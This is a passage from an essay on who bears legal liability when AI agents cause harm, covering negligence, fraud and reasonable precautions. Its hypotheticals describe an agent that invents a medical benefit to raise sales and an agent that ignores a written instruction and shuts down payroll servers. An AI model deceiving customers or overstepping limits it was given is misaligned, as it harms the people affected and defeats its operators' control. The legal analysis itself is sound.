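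Desai and Riedl complain that Kolt's proposals are too vague for engineers to use. That is partly fair, since a programmer can't directly implement "serve a wider range of interests." But better engineering doesn't decide who is liable when a system fails, and Kolt at least tries to answer that question. The two sides are closer than their terms for AI agents, "actors" and "fundamentally software," suggest, since neither wants the agent itself to carry the blame and both treat human agency as an analogy.

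### Responsibility without a verdict on the machine

People have long been held legally responsible for harm done by their machines, animals and employees. A factory owner may have to pay for a boiler that explodes, a farmer for a bull that gets out, and a shop for an assistant who cheats a customer. The boiler has no goals, the bull has some, and the assistant can explain hers. Courts could hear all these cases without a theory of agency because they could ask what the owner, the farmer and the shop had done or allowed.

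The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic, but it overstates the difficulty of assigning liability. It describes the law on civil wrongs as traditionally requiring a clear causal link between human intent and harm, which is difficult to find when an AI agent does something that nobody programmed or anticipated. Yet a driver who looks at her phone and hits a cyclist is liable even though she didn't intend to hit anyone. Proving carelessness may be hard when dozens of people built the system, but that is a problem of evidence and of dividing the blame. Records of what an agent did, and an identifier that shows which agent did it, would help with both.

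A principle from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, covers many of the remaining cases: people shouldn't owe others less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If a shop would be liable for an assistant who lied to a customer, it should be liable for software that told the same lie. A court can apply this principle whether the software is a tool, an agent or both.

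This approach runs into trouble with offences that depend on intention. Fraud, for example, generally requires somebody to have meant to deceive. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to increase sales, and the agent invents a medical benefit for a brand of tea. If nobody at the company knew, perhaps no one has committed fraud, even though customers were deceived as thoroughly as they would be by a human swindler. Deciding that the agent intended to deceive them wouldn't help much, because a prison sentence would have no effect on it. Lawmakers could instead keep the focus on what people did by making it an offence to let such an agent sell to the public without proper checks.

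Courts can usually hold people responsible without deciding what an AI system is, but they need to know how it behaves, because that determines which precautions were reasonable. Suppose two companies use the same cost-cutting agent. The first tells it in writing never to stop the payroll servers and does nothing more, assuming that a machine does what it is told. The second has read about agents that ignored written limits, so it also removes the agent's permission to switch those servers off. If the agent stops the first company's payroll, "it was only a tool, and we told it not to" will be a poor defence, because the employees' lawyer will ask why the company didn't remove that permission too.
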